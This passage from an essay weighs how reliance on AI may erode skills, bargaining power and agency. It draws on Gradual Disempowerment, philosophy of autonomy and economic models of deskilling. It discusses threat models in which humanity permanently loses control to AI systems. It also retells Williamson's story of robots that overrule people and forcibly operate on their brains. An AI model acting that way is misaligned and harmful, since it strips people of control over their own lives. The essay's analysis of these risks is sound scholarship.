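The precise thresholds in Lambiotte's model deserve little confidence. He did not fit the model to data, and he acknowledges that the people in it are identical and copy others without looking ahead. Real people can plan, so Helen might accept two bad months for many better years, and her firm could pay her while she retrained. In a further test, Lambiotte also found that lock-in is weaker if skilled people get more out of AI than unskilled ones.

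The models describe a real difficulty, because returning to working without AI usually makes people worse off at first and benefits them only later. Even so, dependence makes a group's work worse only if AI is less useful than the skill it replaced, perhaps because its price rose or its quality fell. If AI stays better than any expert, people who keep using it are not making a mistake by the standard of these models, which count only the value of the work.

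### When institutions no longer need people

Helen would be less vulnerable to a supplier or a government if it needed something from her in return. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that being needed in this way is a large part of why modern societies serve people as well as they do. People influence economies and states deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because others need them. Firms pay wages because they need workers, who then spend the money on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have reasons to educate people and to avoid provoking them too far.

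AI could remove these reasons by doing the work. For over a century, about 60 per cent of US income has gone to labour. If that share fell towards zero, most people would lose their main source of spending power, and strikes would no longer be a threat. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which can give less attention to its citizens. Culture could change too. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to die out. AI systems could keep such ideas going without human followers.

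Competition would make this hard to stop, because firms and countries that kept people in charge would fall behind those that did not. Remedies for one problem could also make another worse. If the state paid everyone an income to replace lost wages, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but decide less and less. In the worse one, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

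Much of this argument still holds if every AI system serves its user faithfully. An employer can replace workers more completely with a faithful system than with an unreliable one. A human soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd, but an obedient machine will not, so a machine that is faithful to the government is a danger to everyone else. Companies also continue to compete, since each may want a system that helps it beat the others.

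Other parts of the argument become weaker if every AI system does what its user wants. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy devoted mostly to AI's own activities, AI systems that in effect own themselves, and a culture produced by and for machines. Under that assumption, some person or organisation has to want these things, or at least allow them as a side effect of something else.

Sharma and colleagues suggest a more gradual route, in which people first lose out to teams of humans and AI. They worry that if the humans on these teams leave value judgements to the AI, the teams could win on efficiency while their work reflects human values less and less. Users of even a faithful system might gradually cause this if they accepted its drafts as readily as some people accept Claude's.

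### The main replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power, but sees little reason to think everyone would unless AI systems were misaligned. A few dozen people may control the leading countries and AI companies. Truthful AI systems would warn them if their rivalry was leading to disaster, so it is hard to see why they would keep competing until they too lost control.

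This is a strong reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but a warning helps only people who can act on it. The head of a company may believe that a race is ruinous and still expect to lose everything by dropping out alone. An agreement among a few dozen people is at least much easier than one among millions. The user may also be an organisation, and a system that faithfully pursues a company's profits or a ministry's targets may serve an aim that none of the organisation's staff would choose for the world. On balance, faithful AI seems more likely to concentrate power in a few hands than to take it from everyone, though Helen would have little influence in either case.

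*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for AI agents, offers a different reply, arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives, regulate AI and redistribute its profits. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that elections may continue but matter less, because a government that doesn't need its citizens faces fewer consequences for ignoring them. Their comparison with oil states supports this only as a tendency, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when the state needs its citizens less, especially if they are in place beforehand.

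Some AI researchers expect a technical solution. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigibility would prevent this kind of loss. A corrigible system lets people correct it and acts as an extension of them. Such systems would help users stay in charge of their own affairs, but they would not give workers bargaining power once nobody needed their work, and a perfectly corrigible system could also serve a dictator.

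*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios do not explain in enough detail the social mechanisms they rely on. The objection has some force here, because Kulveit and colleagues describe the pressures on institutions more fully than they describe how voters, courts and unions might resist. People have often organised against a loss of power when they noticed it, and this loss would affect almost everybody.

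### What would make the loss catastrophic

A whole profession could come to depend on AI without any catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the term "permanent human disempowerment" for something much more severe, in which humanity loses both meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and every realistic means of getting it back. This could happen while people remained numerous and prosperous. Handing over decisions is not enough, because people can often take them back. People can also keep meaningful influence without supervising every machine, so long as they can challenge important decisions and change the rules under which the machines operate.

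The loss would therefore have to be very widespread. If one large country kept its experts and its citizens' bargaining power, it could preserve skills and institutions that other countries might later copy. Reliance on a few AI suppliers makes a widespread loss more likely. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through direct software connections in 2025. A fault in one of these services could affect thousands of firms at once, whereas people in different firms seldom all make the same mistake at the same time. Competition could also spread the loss, because a country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence might become weaker than its rivals.

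The loss would also have to be permanent, which is harder to establish. Total knowledge collapse is permanent in the main model of Acemoglu and colleagues, but it is not permanent if even a few people keep contributing. Lambiotte counted a group as locked in if most of its members still relied on AI after 400 time units, which is nearly eight years if each unit is a week. Most members of such a group would eventually stop relying on AI by chance, and a government could make this happen sooner by paying for retraining.

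A loss of influence could be harder to reverse, because the people who most wanted to reverse it would have lost the power to do so. A strike would not help them if nobody needed their work, and a government with AI police might stop a protest before it began. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why elections, agreements between leaders, and pressure from less affected countries would all keep failing. Kulveit and colleagues give plausible reasons why each might fail, but do not show that all would.

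## Whether ability and agency matter when our needs are met

Much of the fear of losing influence is a fear of what would follow, such as poverty or a government that nobody can restrain. Suppose none of that happens. Helen can no longer read a contract, but she will never have to, because her system never fails, nobody can withdraw it or raise its price, and it will do what she intends for the rest of her life and her son's.

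Whether she has lost anything important depends on why her abilities were worth having. They helped her achieve other things, but she may also have had reason to value them for their own sake, as people value a friendship that brings them no advantage.

### What is left of the practical reasons

Helen had two reasons to keep up her reading: to manage if the system broke down and to catch its mistakes. Neither applies if the system never fails.

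Mistakes about Helen herself are different, because she usually knows best what she wants. The system may draft two truthful letters to her brother, and she may realize only when she reads them that one isn't what she meant. So she still has to know what she wants for the system to serve her intentions, unless it can predict that better than she can.

People also don't need bargaining power in the thought experiment, where nobody can take the help away. But a law or a company's promise can guarantee that help only while somebody can enforce it, and people whose work nobody needs may be unable to. So bargaining power still matters when we ask how the thought experiment could come true.

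No real supplier can give Helen such a guarantee, so she still has good practical reasons to keep some skill and influence. But imagining the guarantee is useful, because anything that still seems wrong with her life must then be wrong for a reason other than risk.

### Three thought experiments

Jack Williamson imagined help of this kind in his story *With Folded Hands*, published in the magazine Astounding (1947). Small black robots, the humanoids, arrive in a town to "serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They charge nothing and do everything better than people. They take over the police and the banks, and ruin Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot. They intend to put a humanoid driver in every car, because they consider driving too dangerous for people. If people resist, the humanoids operate on their brains, and the patients are happy afterwards. At the end of the story, Underhill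 sits with his hands folded because he has nothing left to do.

The story is frightening for several reasons, since the humanoids overrule people, forbid them every risk and leave them idle. When Underhill says he would rather run his own business, a humanoid tells him he has no choice. An intent-aligned system would have let him keep the shop. Helen is more like one of Underhill's salesmen, who rings to say he is quitting because he has a humanoid of his own and it says he needn't work any more. A reader who pities the salesman as well as Underhill is objecting to more than coercion, and must think that people can lose something even when they gladly accept help.

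In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines an experience machine to test whether anything matters to people besides how their lives feel. The machine stimulates the brain of someone floating in a tank so that they think they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in, partly because they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them.

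Status quo bias may explain some of these refusals. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along. About half of the students who were told nothing about their real lives chose to stay.

Helen's life is also quite unlike life in the machine. Her clients' contracts really are sound and her brother really did answer kindly. Only her part in these things has shrunk. The thought experiment somewhat supports the view that more than experience matters, but it doesn't show that Helen must bring about the good things in her life herself.

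We come closer to that question if we suppose that Helen can press a switch and instantly regain any skill she has lost, as good as it was at its best. Nick Bostrom considers something similar in his book *Deep Utopia*. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, people in Bostrom's imagined future could learn without study because AI would edit their brains to add information and skills.

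With the switch, Helen can immediately recover anything she loses through disuse. If she still has a reason to read contracts, it must be that reading them is worth doing in itself, which is hard to believe of a commercial lease. The switch can't restore her son's algebra, because he never learned any. Bostrom's brain editing could give it to him, but he still wouldn't have worked anything out for himself.

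### Choosing a plan of life

John Stuart Mill thought that working things out for oneself was a large part of what makes a human life valuable. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues against simply doing whatever is customary. The experience behind a custom may be narrow, or earlier generations may have misread it. A custom that suits most people may also not suit a particular person. Mill adds that even when a custom is good and does suit someone, following it only because it is the custom does not develop their judgement, because the mind, like the muscles, improves only with use.

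Advice from a perfect system would be neither narrow nor unsuitable, so only Mill's complaint about unused powers applies to it. Mill accepts that a man might be "guided in some good path, and kept out of harm's way" without observing, judging or deciding anything, but asks what such a man would be worth as a human being. He also imagines machines in human form that build houses, try lawsuits and say prayers. He thinks that exchanging even the imperfect people of his own day for these machines would be a considerable loss.

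But nobody is proposing to replace Helen with her system, and Mill's argument applies only if she stops choosing. She may just choose other things instead. With the leases off her desk, she might have time to think, for the first time in years, about how she wants to live. Mill himself calls this a matter of degree, since it would be absurd to live as if nobody had learnt anything before. His argument is strong against a system that decides what she should do about her mother, but weak against one that does her tax return.

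### Having enough to choose from

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of what else a self-directed life requires. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he imagines a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to stay alive. The man can decide when to eat and whether to scratch his left ear, but hardly anything else. Wall points out in *Autonomy and Options* that nobody has coerced or tricked this man, yet he can't live on his own terms. He needs worthwhile options as well as a sound mind and freedom from interference.

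Raz also describes a woman who shares a small island with an animal that constantly hunts her. Her decisions matter enormously, but she can think about nothing except staying alive, so she isn't autonomous either. Critics of helpful AI fear that people will become like the man in the pit, but many people's lives are already more like the woman's. Someone with two jobs and a sick parent, for example, makes hard choices all day but has very little say in how her life goes.

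Wall treats autonomy as one part of a person's welfare, good for her whether or not she wants it. He agrees with stricter philosophers that a person who freely chooses to let someone else decide everything doesn't stay autonomous. His example, taken from Mill, is women who freely entered polygamous marriages and, in Mill's view, gave up their freedom by doing so. Since people also shape their lives through binding commitments, Wall requires them to keep only enough options open, not all of them. Helen would still have plenty if she handed over her tax returns for life, but not if she handed over everything.

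This view also makes Sen's idea of effective freedom less appealing. Wall imagines someone who reliably gets what she would choose but has no control over whether she gets it. He thinks her life lacks something even though it suits her. Helen's life is close to this if the system acts before she has made up her mind, but not if she gives the instructions and can change them.

Wall doesn't think more options are always better, because some are so tempting that they lead people away from their own plans, as the Sirens' song lured sailors in Greek myth. The button that showed chess players the best move was a mild case. Raz went further and held that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of good things, which would mean that a system could remove every bad option without losing anything of value. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that this is too strong. A person who never had the chance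 to treat her brother badly deserves less credit for treating him well.

In the capability approach, Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum judge people's lives by what they are really able to do and be. In Sen's example, a man who fasts may eat as little as a man who starves, but only the man who fasts could have chosen to eat. By this standard, Helen needs to be able to read a contract but doesn't need to read one. If she has the switch, she has kept the capability, though Mill would object that she never uses it.

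Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), includes both play and practical reason, meaning the ability to form an idea of a good life and plan for it. She thinks governments should generally secure these capabilities and leave adults free not to use them. Children are an exception, because they may have to use an ability now to have it later. Her approach would therefore leave Helen largely free to spend her evenings as she likes, but could require her son to practice algebra.

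### Help that leaves room for effort

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks in *Free to Optimize* (2009) what kind of help would leave people in charge of their lives. In his example, an extremely powerful AI aims to ensure that a man makes at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750 by himself, so it gives him $250. The AI seems to have done almost nothing, but it would have given him the whole million if it had predicted that he would sit at home.

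If the man earns e dollars by his own work, under this policy he ends up with e or $1,000,000, whichever is larger, so his work doesn't change his total until he earns more than a million. If a second AI instead gave him $1,000,000 whatever he did, he would end up with $1,000,000 + e, and every dollar he earned would add to his total. The second AI gives him 4,000 times as much as the first and interferes less with his life.

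Yudkowsky worries that this makes the value of help depend on the AI's exact reasoning, which seems an odd thing for the man to care about. A commenter on the essay suggests a simpler test, which is to ask what the AI would have done if the man had worked more or less. That seems right, and it makes the idea much easier to apply to Helen. If her system would quietly fix any mistake she made in a contract, her care makes no difference to her clients.

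However, every safety net works like the first AI. A state that guarantees everyone $20,000 a year also tops people up when they fall short, and hardly anyone thinks it has taken over their lives. Whether a guarantee does that depends on how high it is compared with what people might do for themselves. A system that rescued Helen only from ruin would leave nearly everything to her.

Expecting help can also weaken people's motivation, as happens to some heirs with large trust funds. An AI could try to avoid this by pretending it wouldn't help, then stepping in when things went badly. Yudkowsky rejects this because people can want to actually steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. He would prefer a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to understand and use in their own plans. People don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplane, for example, because they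 know it has no exceptions. Another commenter doubted that such improved rules could stay simple. A vaccine comes close, though, since it removes a danger and leaves people to do what they like with their health.

### Achievement

In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher argues that robots will make people less able and less willing to act as responsible moral agents. People would become moral patients, whose interests matter but who do little for anyone. Chan, in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, replies that Danaher must first show that AI will be friendly and that people will rely on it too much. Friendly AI is a premise of Helen's case. The chess players' growing use of the button is some evidence of over-reliance, though playing a game is very different from making a moral decision.

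*Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, a later paper by Danaher and Nyholm, makes a narrower claim about work. They judge an achievement by the value of the result, how far the person caused it other than by luck, how much effort or dedication it took, and whether it was voluntary. A lottery winner hasn't achieved her wealth. Automation threatens all of these except voluntariness. Danaher and Nyholm compare workers who only maintain the machines to a musician's road crew, who matter to the concert but don't play. If Helen's system writes a brilliant contract from a one-line request, her client is as well off as if Helen had written it herself, but Helen has little to be proud of.

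Three years after his defeat by AlphaGo, the Go champion Lee Sedol announced his retirement. He said that he could not be at the top even if he became the number one player. Yet he was as good at Go as before and could still have beaten nearly anyone alive. He lost his standing because a program could play better than he could, even though it never played on his behalf.

In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) accepts that automation will prevent some achievements but sees no proof of an overall loss, because automation may also make new ones possible. He also finds it odd that Danaher and Nyholm use the example of warehouse workers who collect goods along a route set by an algorithm. If such workers are worse off, he thinks it is mainly because they have become subservient to the machine, and that their real loss is autonomy.

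Switching off the system may not restore Helen's sense of achievement. Danaher and Nyholm argue that nobody earns more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder, and that finding an easier way can itself be an achievement.

### Perry's argument against benevolent AI

In *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, the psychology researcher Miya Perry (2023) argues that designing a benevolent AI is the wrong project because it hands machines a moral agency that belongs to people and assumes that human values are stable enough to write down. Perry thinks that what people call their values comes largely from their upbringing, their habits and sometimes their injuries, and that new surroundings often reveal that they wanted something else.

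One of Perry's examples is a person who keeps choosing harsh, judgemental friends as a way of seeking the love of harsh parents. If asked about their values, this person might sincerely mention safety and love. A system that acted on those words, as the person understood them, would find them more harsh friends. Other people had probably already advised the person to find kinder friends, and kind people had been available for years. Neither helped until the person understood the pattern.

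Perry's alternative is a chatbot that asks questions instead of giving advice. Jimmy comes home miserable because a girl didn't laugh at his jokes. The chatbot asks him to name the feeling, recall five or six other times he felt it and look for what they have in common. He comes to see "I'm not worth people's time" as a habit of thought rather than a fact. The chatbot needs no theory of what is good for him to do this.

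This argument works well against a system that learns once what Helen wants and then acts on that forever, but less well against one that keeps asking her. Jimmy's chatbot is itself benevolent in the ordinary sense, since its designers chose questions they thought would do him good. Perry has shown that people need to take part in discovering what they value, but a helper can be present while they do it. People can also hand over a task such as a tax return without discovering anything deep about themselves.

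### If only welfare counts

Hedonists can accept much of this psychology and still deny that Helen has lost anything, as long as nobody is less happy as a result. In Williamson's story, the humanoids operate on the brain of their inventor, Sledge, after he tries to destroy them. He wakes up with no memory of his former life and says he is happy. A consistent hedonist must accept the uncomfortable conclusion that the operation was good for him if it made the rest of his life pleasant enough.

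Desire theorists can avoid this, because Sledge wanted very much not to have the operation. On their view, agency matters to the people who want it. Yudkowsky plainly wants it, and so does Underhill. But Mill complained that most people saw no value in individuality, and Wall observes that few people make autonomy a goal. On this view, many users could therefore hand over almost everything to AI without loss. However, the help itself may have changed what they want. A desire theorist can count only the desires people would have if well informed, but then has to explain why Helen's present contentment fails that test and her old pride in her work doesn't.

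People who defend agency can also make life without help sound better than it is. For many people, it means pain or exhausting work. Bostrom says in an interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), that ending such evils would possibly be reason enough to want an AI utopia. The host, Spencer Greenberg, had heard of a tribe who expected the afterlife to be like ordinary life, except that the cows would give more milk. That is a sensible hope for herders, though Greenberg wasn't certain the story was true.

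Relief of this kind often gives people more agency as well as more comfort. A man whose arthritis goes into remission, for example, can garden again. So Mill and Raz have as much reason to welcome such relief as a hedonist does.

Free time doesn't always do people good. After the factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, the sociologists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that unemployed villagers borrowed about half as many library books as before, although they had far more time to read. But the villagers were poor, worried and surrounded by others in the same position, so their listlessness is weak evidence about people who stop working because they have everything they need. Heirs and contented pensioners may be a better guide, and some of them flourish.

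### Purposes that survive

Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, yet Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022. Runners still race although cars are faster. The blog Astral Codex Ten's review of *Deep Utopia* gives the example of climbing Everest, where a helicopter could save climbers the trouble but everyone knows that would be cheating.

Bostrom calls such goals artificial purposes. A golfer wants to get the ball into eighteen holes using only a club, so the restriction is part of the goal and no machine can achieve it for her. This answers Danaher and Nyholm's worry about arbitrary difficulty fairly well. They concede that Lee's victories were achievements because they displayed excellence, although it made no difference to the world who won.

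But the chess example is weaker than it seems. People now play chess alongside working and raising children, and may enjoy it partly because it is a rest from both. Besides, a solicitor can't treat her clients' contracts as a sport, and few solicitors will want to read old leases for pleasure.

*Deep Utopia* imagines a life in which people hardly ever need to do anything for practical reasons. Nick Bostrom's website calls this condition "post-instrumental". Hammerton explains that Bostrom sees the loss of paid work as the easier problem, which a good culture of leisure could solve. The harder problem is that AI could also do the things people do for themselves in their free time. For example, nobody would need to exercise, because tiny machines could train their muscles while they slept. Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's outer skeleton and wonders what would give people's lives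 a shape if those needs disappeared.

The Independent reports that he offers "five rings of defence" against futility. Besides artificial purposes, they include richer experiences, such as enjoying natural beauty or quantum physics with an enhanced mind, and what he calls sociocultural entanglement. This last is the most useful for Helen. If one person wants another to do something personally, no machine can do it instead. Greenberg's example is a wedding speech. The couple may be disappointed to learn that an AI wrote it, even if it is excellent. Traditions can work the same way, because robots that performed a family's rituals would not be keeping them up.

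Helen's brother may likewise want to hear from her rather than from a tactful machine, and her mother may want Helen herself to visit. These purposes already exist, and better AI doesn't remove them. The *Book Review* finds it gimmicky to create such a purpose artificially, as when one person promises to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb does some good. That objection doesn't apply to Helen's mother, whose loneliness wasn't contrived to give Helen something to do.

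Such purposes last only as long as people want one another's company. A friend of Greenberg's still preferred to discuss her problems with him, but she already preferred an AI to some of her other friends. Bostrom accepts that companion systems may become more charming than people, and he isn't sure whether an aversion to this is wisdom or prejudice. If Helen's mother came to prefer the machine's company, her mother might be less lonely, but Helen would lose one of her purposes.

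Hammerton mentions a deeper objection, based on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life must produce something of value. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating good things may be enough, and that even if such lives had less meaning, their beauty and pleasure might make up for it. Hammerton points out that Bostrom never explains how to weigh meaning against beauty and pleasure.

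### What each side has to deny

Someone who thinks Helen has lost nothing can argue that her needs are secure and that abilities matter only for the pleasant experience or satisfied desire they bring, which she has anyway. Mill, Raz and Wall must deny that abilities matter only for what they bring. Yudkowsky can accept this and still say that a person who wants to steer her own life has an unsatisfied desire as long as something else is steering it. Anyone who doubts that Helen's needs are secure can reject the argument without taking a view on what welfare is.

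The critics must also assume that good help leaves people with less to decide and achieve than they would otherwise have. Bostrom can agree with Mill that passive contentment isn't enough and still reject this assumption. It is probably false for the woman on Raz's island and true for Underhill. Whether it holds for Helen depends on what she does with her evenings and whether she still makes the decisions that nobody else can make for her.

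The case for valuing agency in itself is much more convincing for running one's own life than for any particular skill. Because Helen has the switch with her, she has no reason to mind that she can't read a lease this morning. But the switch could not protect her ability to decide how to live, because someone who had lost that ability could not decide when to press it.

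## Weighing the losses against the benefits

Helen has no switch that brings back her skills, so she has to decide whether her system is worth what it may cost her. A fair comparison depends on:

- what would happen without the AI
- how large the gain and the loss are
- when each of them arrives
- how easily she could reverse the loss
- who gains and who pays
- how sure anyone can be about all this.

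Helen's firm might compare her with an equally skilled solicitor who works without AI, and would probably find that she gets more done. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows how such a finding can mislead. In its model, people build skill through effort, and AI makes a person more productive at any given level of skill. But people with AI make less effort, so over the years more of them end up with little skill, and the group's average output can fall. Comparing people of equal skill hides this loss because it leaves out AI's effect on skill.

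If Helen is deciding whether to start using AI, she should compare working with it to working with the skill she would keep without it. If she is deciding whether to stop after ten years of use, she has to consider how well she could work with the skill she has left.

### Patients and their doctors

In medicine, the gain and the loss can fall on different people. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned women in the national breast-screening programme to have their X-rays read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the usual method. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. False alarms did not rise significantly. Most of the extra cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, so finding them early probably helped.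 An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a smaller difference (6.1 against 5.1) that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Suppose breast radiologists' unaided detection then fell by about a fifth, from 5 cancers per 1,000 women to 4. The Polish colonoscopy doctors' unaided detection fell by about that much, for reasons still in dispute. Radiologists would find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than before while the AI worked, and 1 fewer whenever it was down. The AI would have to be down about 58 per cent of the time before women were worse off overall. On these figures, patients should want the AI even if every radiologist loses some skill.

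That conclusion would change if the lost skill also made radiologists worse at working with AI. A drop of one fifth, from 6.4 to 5.1, would erase nearly all of the gain. Hospitals therefore need to know how well doctors perform with AI after several years of using it, as well as how well they perform when it breaks down.

Doctors may mind the loss for their own sake. Lenharo mentions a survey of American health workers in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Their worry deserves some weight, but a hospital shouldn't miss a cancer today to protect a radiologist's pride in her skill. Later patients may need that skill, which is a better reason to preserve it.

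Hospitals also partly control how much practice their radiologists lose. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that whoever runs the system decides how much work it saves by choosing which images get less human attention. A hospital could save less work to keep its radiologists in better practice, but it would then need more of their time.

### Output now and skill later

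Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, put this kind of choice into a formula. A worker with skill S who uses AI for a share u of her work produces

(1 − u)S + (a + bS − cu)u.

The first part is the work she still does herself. In the second part, a is what the AI adds regardless of who uses it, and b is how much more it adds when the user is skilled. The term with c reflects diminishing returns, since people hand over the easiest tasks first. Filling in standard reports has a high a and a low b, because a senior partner gets little more out of the AI than a beginner does. Advising a client on strategy has a low a and a high b.

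Her skill changes at the rate

κ[M(1 − u) − S],

where M is the most skill she could have and κ is how fast she learns and forgets. If she never uses AI, her skill approaches M. If she uses it for half her work, it approaches half of M, and if she uses it for everything, it approaches zero.

This rule is harsh, because a solicitor who reads half as many contracts as before may well keep far more than half her skill. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their model leaves out both AI that teaches its users and any new skills people gain by working with AI.

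Even a manager who knows exactly how much skill a worker will lose may choose to use AI, because the gains come first. Consistent with this, one example uses a tool with a = 1 and b = 1 and takes the other values from one of Caosun and Aral's illustrations (c = 1, κ = 0.3, M = 1 and a discount rate of 10 per cent, which is how much less the manager values output for each year of delay). The manager's best choice is to use AI for an eighth of the work. Output immediately rises from 1 to 1.11, falls back to 1 after about seven years and eventually settles at 0.98. The early gains still outweigh the small permanent loss, since the discounted total is 10.16 with AI and 10 without it.

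A manager who cared as much about distant years as about the next one would not accept this bargain, but such bargains look more worthwhile the more impatient the manager is. In another illustration, a manager who expects to stay for three years uses AI for 26 per cent of the work, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14 per cent. The manager's choice leaves the worker with about 14 per cent less skill than her own choice would have.

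A worker is in what Caosun and Aral call an augmentation trap when she ends up worse off, by her own reckoning, than if her firm had never adopted AI. She can't fall into it if she decides how much she uses AI, foresees the results and acts on what she foresees, because she could always have refused to use it. But the chess players knew the button was bad for them and pressed it anyway, so knowing about the harm may not be enough to protect her.

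### A worked example

For illustration, suppose a = 0.5, b = 0.9 and c = 0.4, and Helen uses AI for half her work.

| Helen's skill | Output without AI | Output with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.91 |

At first, AI raises her output from 1 to 1.1. If her skill later falls to 0.8, her output with AI is 0.91, which is lower than when she started but higher than the 0.8 she could now manage alone. She may regret having started to use AI and still be right to keep using it, at least until she has time to rebuild her skill.

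Whether she should have started depends on when the fall comes. Suppose her skill holds steady for T years and then drops to 0.8 for good. She gains 0.1 a year before the drop and loses 0.09 a year after it. If r is her discount rate, adopting AI pays when

0.1(1 − e^(−rT)) > 0.09e^(−rT).

So r times T must exceed the natural logarithm of 1.9, about 0.64. The drop must therefore not come for nearly 13 years if her discount rate is 5 per cent, or for 6.4 years if it is 10 per cent.

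Helen may also value her skill for its own sake. If she loses 0.5 a year for this reason with each unit of lost skill, she loses a further 0.1 a year from the drop, and r times T must exceed about 1.06. She would now need more than 21 good years if r is 5 per cent, and nearly 11 if it is 10 per cent.

These calculations treat the loss as permanent, but Helen will retire. If she has thirty years of work left, counts every year equally and cares only about output, using AI is worthwhile as long as the drop doesn't come before about fourteen years have passed.

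The example is more favorable to AI than Caosun and Aral's own rule for skill, under which using AI for half her work would reduce Helen's skill to 0.5 and her output to about 0.63. With κ at 0.3, her output would fall below its starting level within ten months, and using AI this much would not be worthwhile at either discount rate. Whether AI use is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how fast and how far skill falls, and a firm would have to measure both to do this calculation properly.

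A firm would also have to keep measuring AI's effects. Caosun and Aral point out that output rises at first whether AI will help or harm in the long run, so a firm can't tell from early results which kind of tool it has bought. They recommend testing workers regularly without AI and asking them to explain their reasoning.

### Winners and losers

A total can also hide that one person gains while another loses. The manager in the model gets the gain and may leave before the loss occurs. The worker is left with weaker skills and may not find another job. Caosun and Aral expect an engineer in a city with many employers to resist this more than one in a company town, because her skill lets her leave.

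An employer's interest in maintaining workers' skills won't necessarily protect the people most at risk. Singh and colleagues find that a firm that only wants a fallback for when AI fails gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn. When workers can easily change jobs, the firm may give the most practice to its most skilled workers instead, to attract them.

AI that mainly helps the unskilled can divide people further. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, everyone could reach a skill of 5. People who start below about 1.67 use AI so much that they lose all their skill, while people who start above that level use little or none and reach 5. A slightly more impatient manager can move a worker from one group to the other.

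Whole generations can gain or lose too. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models an economy in which people must do junior work before they can do senior work. When a machine is only slightly cheaper than a junior worker, it lowers junior pay and raises senior pay by about the same amount. New workers then earn as much over their lives as before, but more of it comes later. Some choose careers that need no experience, so in the long run the economy has fewer experienced people and produces less. People who are already senior when the machine arrives, as Helen would be but her son would not, get the higher pay without having had the lower pay.

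This outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Preventing the fall in output would therefore hurt somebody, probably people like Helen. An efficient outcome can still be unfair, and a government would have to decide whose interests should give way. Output doesn't have to fall, because a machine that saves a lot of money raises it in the long run. When Asriyan and colleagues applied their model to industrial robots in the United States, total output rose, but so many people left the labour force that measured economic growth almost vanished.

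*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. It also cites payroll data suggesting that AI may already be harming young Americans' job prospects. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 per cent lower in June 2026 than it would have been had it kept pace with other occupations. Experienced workers in those occupations showed no comparable gap. Other factors have also hurt young workers, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, thinks AI's role is limited.

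The losers may also change over time. In Catrinescu's main forecast, firms need fewer juniors at first, but later AI lets juniors do work that once needed seniors, and their share of the staff rises from 58 to 66 per cent by 2035. Because fewer juniors get the practice that would make them senior, the firm's output is 1.5 per cent lower than it should be by 2035 and 9 per cent lower by 2050. The exact figures depend on guesses about how fast AI will take over expert work. But if the pattern is right, a firm that reviews its use of AI after three years will find the savings and miss the later losses.

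### Keeping a way back

A loss matters less if people can undo it. With the recovery rate κ at 0.3, a worker in Caosun and Aral's model who gives up AI regains half of her lost skill in about 2.3 years. In the model in *The AI Skill Trap*, by contrast, people who have relied heavily on AI for long enough never give it up, because they would lose more by rebuilding their skill than they could gain from it over the rest of their career. Age therefore matters a great deal, since a solicitor of thirty has much longer to use a rebuilt skill than one of sixty. Colleagues matter too. Lambiotte found that even a temporary period of cheap AI can leave a whole group dependent on it.

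If Helen can't easily go back, she has a reason to be careful that the earlier sums leave out. Suppose she thinks giving up close reading is equally likely to leave her 10 better off or 8 worse off. On average she gains 1, so judging by the average alone, she should give it up. But suppose she can keep in practice for a year, which leaves her 1 worse off, while she finds out whether she minds. She ends up 9 better off if she doesn't mind and gives up close reading, or 1 worse off if she does mind and goes back to it. This plan is worth 4 on average.

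Option value is economists' term for the extra value of being able to choose later, with better information. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it can justify delaying an irreversible decision, such as building on wild land. Option value depends on the chance of learning something. If Helen would know no more after a year than she does now, she would have given up 1 for nothing.

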